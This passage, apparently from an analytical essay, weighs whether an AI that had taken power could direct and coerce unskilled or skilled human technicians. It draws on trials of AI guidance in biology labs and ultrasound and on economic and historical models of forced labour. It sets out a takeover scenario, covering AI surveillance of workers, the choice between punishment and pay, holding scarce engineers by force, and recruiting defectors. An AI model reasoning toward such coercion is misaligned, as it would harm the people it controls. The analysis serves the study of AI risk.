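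The largest trial was much harder. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks included growing human cells and assembling DNA. The researchers randomly gave about half of the participants access to the best AI models of the time and the rest access only to the internet without AI. The staff did not teach the participants how to do the work.

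Doctors and nurses have also tried software that tells people how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, gave eight nurses half a day of training and a few practice patients, then compared their scans of 240 patients with experts' scans. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, had ten local staff in rural Australia scan 181 patients using different software.

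| Task | Who did it | Success with AI guidance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks and a tourniquet | 12 students | 70% at the first try | 29% with paper instructions, 20% with only the goal |
| Small robot repair | 20 people | 95% | 100% in an online version |
| Growing human cells | 153 novices | 69% | 55% with the internet only |
| The core three-part laboratory sequence | The same 153 novices | 5% | 7% with the internet only |
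| Heart scans good enough for four main questions | 8 nurses in two hospitals | 100% | 100% for experts |
| Complete heart scans in rural practice | 10 local staff | 45% | none |

The laboratory trial surprised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that those surveyed had expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish the core sequence, against 12 percent of the other group. Only nine people across both groups finished it, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data are consistent with anything from a slightly lower chance of success to one 2.6 times as high.

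The AI group did get further through the work. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Its members had the most trouble assembling DNA, where the AI often recommended the wrong materials and the novices couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because much of the skill lay in seeing how someone holds a tool or what healthy cells look like.

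The AI's own knowledge doesn't seem to have been the main limit. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes that by early 2025 a model had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that, on biology problems solved at a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The AI working alone often did better still. People got only part of the benefit of the models' knowledge, and they got less of it at the laboratory bench than at a computer.

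Newer models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, and better ways for an AI to instruct people may matter as much. The students with headsets had an AI that could see what they were doing and interrupt them, but 40 percent of the AI group in the laboratory never uploaded a picture. An AI that could watch them work throughout would presumably have caught more of their mistakes.

Instruction still seems to work better for people who already know something. Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice*, found that AI assistance improved heart scans by 10 trainee emergency doctors but not those by 14 novices. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested players of an on-screen game who had to follow an AI's single written request, such as to connect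 two robot parts. They succeeded 74 percent of the time if the game showed them useful information such as part names, and 58 percent if it did not. Unlike a worker with an earpiece, the players could not ask questions.

The medical results need some caution too. Some of the hospital trial's researchers worked for the company that makes the software. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of ultrasound guidance, notes that most studies used short training and judged only image quality. Differences in patients and software may partly explain the gap between the hospital and rural results.

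The trials suggest that an AI could direct unskilled people through upkeep jobs like server repair, where Google's software already does much the same for its technicians. They give much less reason to think it could direct them through a long job in which errors stay hidden for days.

The participants in these trials wanted to succeed. In the robot repair, they needed more exchanges with the AI than the shortest route required, partly because they stopped to ask what it meant. A coerced worker who is frightened or resentful may not ask. He can follow each instruction as he understands it and leave the AI to discover any misunderstanding later.

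### What an AI overseer could see

Cheap supervision saves a coercer money on overseers' wages and can also make reports about the work more reliable. In the earlier example of an enslaved shopkeeper, the reports the owner received were so unreliable that rewards cost him less than punishment. Suppose an AI's cameras and sensors raise the chance of a good report after honest work from 60 to 80 percent, and cut it after careless work from 40 to 20 percent.

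| | Human owner's reports | AI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between good and bad treatment needed | 45 | 15 |
| Average cost of punishing bad reports | 36 | 6 |
| Average cost of rewarding good reports | 27 | 12 |

Better monitoring makes both punishment and rewards cheaper, but punishment becomes the cheaper of the two. A coercer might therefore threaten people in jobs where a human owner would have paid them.

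The result changes if harming the worker loses the coercer enough work. The table assumes a loss of 2 for each unit of pain. With the AI's better information, punishment stays cheaper until the loss reaches 4. The loss is probably small for someone the AI can replace next week, and much larger for an engineer who takes more than a year to train.

The answer depends on whether an AI could judge the work that well. In the hospital trial, the software recorded a clip automatically when it recognized a good view, and 99.7 percent of those clips were good enough for a diagnosis. When nurses had to decide what to record, only 40.5 percent were. Those were probably the harder cases, but the software both instructed the nurses and checked their work, and it did this well when it could recognize a good view.

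Success is harder to recognize in jobs such as yield engineering. An AI that knew how high the yield could have been would hardly need the engineer's judgment. So an AI would tend to have the most trouble supervising the people whose judgment it most needed. There are exceptions, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with the aircraft that prisoners designed for the Soviet police.

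An AI might also need people for their sense of touch. A technician can feel that a bolt is slightly loose, and the AI would have to rely on his report. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, mentioned the argument that robots could compensate for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars add lidar and radar to their cameras. Those sensors would also let an AI check what a worker told it.

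### When nobody else is hiring

A takeover would probably make technicians' alternatives worse, whether or not the AI intended that. Other employers might close, and an AI that controlled the rest would not compete with itself for workers. The table shows how much this would matter in the same version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model as before, for a technician whose success is worth 2 to his employer.

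| | Other employers compete | No other employers, no force | No other employers, and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option (*ū*) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Effort (*a*) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Pay after success | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Punishment after failure | 0.08 | 0.42 | 1.30 |
| Worker's average payoff, after effort | 0.25 | 0 | −0.62 |
| Employer's average profit | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The employer gains 0.13 from the loss of competitors and another 0.17 from force, so more than two-fifths of the total gain comes without threatening anyone. If an AI became the only large employer, people might accept poor terms because they had no others. Lee's hope that people would not put up with such a life doesn't quite address this possibility.

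The model counts only effort, though, and leaving workers with bad alternatives has been less successful at getting careful work from them. In Barbados, the lack of other land kept people cutting cane, a very different task from setting a protective relay. A takeover might also leave some places outside the AI's control. Even a few could matter, as the inland farms of St Vincent did, if technicians could reach them and find people there who wanted their skills.

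A threat also works only if the worker expects to be better off obeying it. If technicians came to believe that the AI would kill everyone as soon as it could, working would gain them only time, and each repair might help the AI reach that point sooner. Some would still work to protect their families for as long as possible. Others would see less reason to obey than a slave or camp prisoner who expected to survive captivity.

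### When there are few technicians

Scarce labor made each serf more valuable to his lord, but it could also give the serf better places to run to. After a complete takeover, workers would have nowhere better to run, so an AI short of relay engineers would have more reason to hold on to each of them by force, as Estonian landlords did with their serfs after the plagues.

But a technician who is hard to replace has some power even if he can't leave. Suppose a chip plant produces 1,000 units a month. Losing one server technician might cut output by half a percent for two weeks, a loss of about 2.5 units. Losing a leading yield engineer might cut output by 5 percent for the 15 months it takes to train another, a loss of 750 units. The AI would give up a lot to avoid that loss and would be reluctant to harm him.

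That power would not necessarily make him free. Engineers in the Soviet design bureaus ate better than camp inmates, and skilled prisoners in German factories were more likely to survive, but they were still prisoners. Judging by these cases, a scarce technician has little reason to expect more than better treatment from a coercer with no rivals.

The number of people an AI needs also affects whether it would use force or pay. Cotra worries most about the stage when it needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because coercing so few might be feasible. But so few would also be cheap to pay. Giving 5,000 specialists $10 million each per year would cost $50 billion a year, a twentieth of what the 20 million ordinary workers would cost. At those wages an AI might find plenty of volunteers, which is presumably why Cotra mentions willing defectors alongside coerced people.
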